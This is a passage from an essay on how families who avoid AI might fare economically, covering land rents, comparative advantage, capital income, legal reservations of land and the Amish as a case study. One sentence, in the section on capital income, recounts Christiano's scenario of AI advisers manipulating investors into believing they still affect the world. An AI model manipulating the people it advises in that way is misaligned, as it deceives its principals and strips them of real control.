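If the family rents, it has to leave, even though it has never dealt with an agent and grows as much food as before. If it owns the land, it is $500 a year short, but it could sell one acre for $20,000, which would cover the shortfall for decades. The county could also help at little cost. If all the land in the county rose fivefold in value and county spending didn't change, a tax rate of 0.3% would raise the same money as before, and the family would again owe $600. Many American states already tax farmland on its value as a farm rather than on what a developer would pay.

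The figures are invented, but richer buyers have taken resources from local people before. The economics writer Noah Smith gives two examples in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Large farms use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In the late 1800s, growing crops for distant buyers probably worsened a famine in India that killed millions, and villagers could go hungry even if they never traded with those buyers.

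Energy may be less of a problem than land, because companies can build more power stations and solar farms. But these take years to build, and solar farms also need land.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a set of markets in which AI agents trade with each other. They use *permeability* to mean how much events in these markets and the human economy can affect each other. They worry most about crashes that spread from one to the other, as might have happened after the 2010 flash crash.

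The family in the example trades nothing with agents, yet permeability is high because both compete for the same land. An agent economy could therefore be almost closed to people as buyers and sellers but still strongly affect the prices they pay. This would be the worst combination for someone trying to stay out, since they would pay the higher rent without access to the cheaper goods.

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest that agents could use a separate currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. This would help the family only if the controls also stopped the agents' owners from spending their gains on land. Completely separating the two economies would make the agent economy useless to people, so some effects will always reach the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that this permeability results from many people's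 choices and that no single actor controls it, so the family can't reduce it by leaving.

### Whether people would still have something to sell

The best-known reply is comparative advantage, the principle that people gain from trade even with a partner who is better at everything. Smith gives an example in which a fixed amount of computing power can produce either $1,000 of medical care or $2,000 of engineering in an hour, while a human doctor produces only $200 of medical care. Hiring the human doctor still makes sense, because using the computing power for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medical care.

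The human doctor keeps the job because computing power is scarce. Smith argues that it will remain scarce however much companies build, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for it. If the value of those uses keeps rising, pay for the work still done by people can rise too.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less hopeful result. In his model, AI can do any job with enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. If AI did only some essential jobs and people did the rest, the human part would hold back the whole economy. AI therefore ends up doing some of every essential job, and people earn whatever it would cost to replace them with computers. In the simplest case, where every job is essential, output is

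*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the amount of computing power, *H* is the amount needed to replace all human work, and *A* is the output from one unit of it. Total wages are *AH*, so they stop growing, while *Q* doesn't.

Restrepo finds that average wages would still be higher than before AI could do every job. But this formula leaves out land. Suppose *A* is 1, *H* is 100, and land rents are 5% of output (ignoring the small amount this would take from wages).

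| Computing power | Output | Total wages | Wages as a share of output | Total land rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 10 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 50 |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 500 |

Workers' total wages could rent all the land ten times over in the first row, but only a fifth of it in the last. Nobody's wages have fallen, and people still gain from trade, but they can no longer afford the land they used to live on.

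Smith accepts this danger. He compares people to horses, which were still good at pulling things after cars arrived but took up city land and human effort that had become more valuable elsewhere. He thinks the reply works only if something limits AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of chips or a legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use. *on comparative advantage and agi* adds that the theory doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or wages that people can live on.

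The outlook is better if physical work stays hard to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model so that tasks such as moving around and handling objects need far more computing power than office work. People can then keep doing essential physical jobs for a long time and receive a lasting share of income. They could do so indefinitely if computing power stopped growing or if some of those tasks proved impossible to automate.

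People who stay out give up some of these gains, because getting them requires trade. But a family that keeps its land, tools and skills can go on growing as much food as before, however productive the machines become. The main danger is therefore that it loses its land, and that depends more on property law and taxes than on whether the family can compete with AI.

### Living on capital income

People could also live on income from shares, land or savings. In the example, the rent on ten acres rose by $8,000 a year. A tenant with $160,000 in shares that paid 5% a year in dividends could cover the increase. If the shares were in the companies bidding for the land, their value might rise along with the rent.

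Most tenants have far less than that. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would probably make inequality grow without end. They explain that in the past, capital and labour needed each other. A rich person who kept buying hammers eventually ran out of workers to use them, so extra hammers became less valuable and workers more valuable. Machines that need no workers would remove this limit, and the people who save most and invest best would keep pulling ahead.

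Trammell and Patel see a worldwide progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, according to Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). The article notes that many separate issues are involved, including how easily machines replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax.

Owning shares may not give people much control either. Christiano imagines investors who own ever more profitable companies on paper, while advisers manipulate them into believing they are affecting the world. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocrats, who started the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of those families stayed comfortable for generations, and a person who only wants to keep a farm doesn't need to run the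 country. Kulveit and colleagues also raise a more serious worry, taken from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, that people might become too weak to defend their property rights.

Capital income would let someone shop at human-run stores and avoid agents day to day, but they would still depend on automated companies for that income.

### Reserving land and work by law

Governments could reserve some jobs, land and energy for people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures including human oversight of important decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect these measures to be temporary. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and a country that forgoes the benefits of AI may end up weaker than one that doesn't.

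Rules that reserve land may last longer than rules that reserve jobs, because inspectors can spot a data centre in a field more easily than they can tell who really made a decision in an office. In the last row of the wage table, setting aside a tenth of the land would cost about 50 in lost rent, which is only 0.5% of output but half of all wages. Workers therefore couldn't easily pay for it themselves, but a government that taxed computing power could.

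Governments would also have to want to do this. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded government to an oil state, which can pay off its elites and army without taxing most citizens. Such a government would have power over people who relied on it for income, and they would have little leverage in return. Norway is an encouraging exception, since it has earned a fortune from oil and remains a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, which may help explain why it stayed one.

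In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these forecasts leave out resistance. In Kulveit's account, feedback between the economy, culture and government only makes matters worse, but Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. This could change the outcome in many places, although he doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. He offers his historical cases as illustrations, not predictions.

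*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that competition may force countries to hand over tasks to AI whether or not their people benefit. Agreements between countries would make national limits on AI use easier to keep, but countries might need AI to negotiate those agreements. The paper also suggests that AI diplomats could help rivals reach deals that human negotiators don't have the time or information to arrange.

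### What the Amish buy and sell

The Amish, a Christian group of roughly 400,000 people living mostly in the United States, are the usual example of a community that chooses its technology. Each local church decides as a group what its members may use. Many churches forbid owning a car or connecting a house to the electricity grid but allow hired drivers, diesel engines and tools that run on compressed air. They often judge a machine by how it would affect family and community life.

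The Amish still take part in the market. In the largest settlements, most households no longer live mainly from farming. They build furniture, sheds and houses for outsiders, and in northern Indiana many men work in factories that make motorhomes. They buy land, fuel, cloth, tools and hospital care. They pay income and property taxes, though American law exempts many of them from Social Security. In 1972 the Supreme Court also allowed them to end their children's schooling at about 14.

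Buyers have sometimes changed how the Amish live. In the 1960s, dairies increasingly wanted farmers to store milk in refrigerated tanks. Many Amish farmers in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, accepted the tanks but used diesel engines to run the cooling, and their churches refused to allow collections on Sundays. Some farmers elsewhere kept their milk in cans and sold it at a lower price to be made into cheese. An Amish workshop could face a similar choice if furniture shops began to order only through automated agents. Outsiders already run websites for some workshops, so they could probably deal with the agents too.

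The history of Amish farming is good evidence against the strongest form of the claim that rivals must automate or disappear. Amish farmers have worked with horses alongside neighbours with tractors for about a century, and the Amish population doubles roughly every 20 years. They manage this partly by using family labour and spending little, and partly because some customers pay extra for their work. The handwork they sell is also the kind of physical labour that may be hardest to automate.

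The Amish also have customers with money, land they can afford and a government that respects their exemptions. The argument from competition predicts that all three will eventually disappear, so the Amish can't show how a community would do without them. The Indigenous peoples of North America are a sobering comparison. Kulveit and colleagues write that many of their cultures are now more vibrant than ever in some ways, yet have little influence in the countries around them. Those peoples also lost most of their land to settlers and governments with the power to take it, and no choice they made about technology could have prevented that.

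Of the three, land is already a problem for the Amish. High prices in Lancaster County have pushed many families into other trades or to cheaper states. Tax rules that protect existing farms would help their owners, but a growing community also has to buy farms for its children at the market price.
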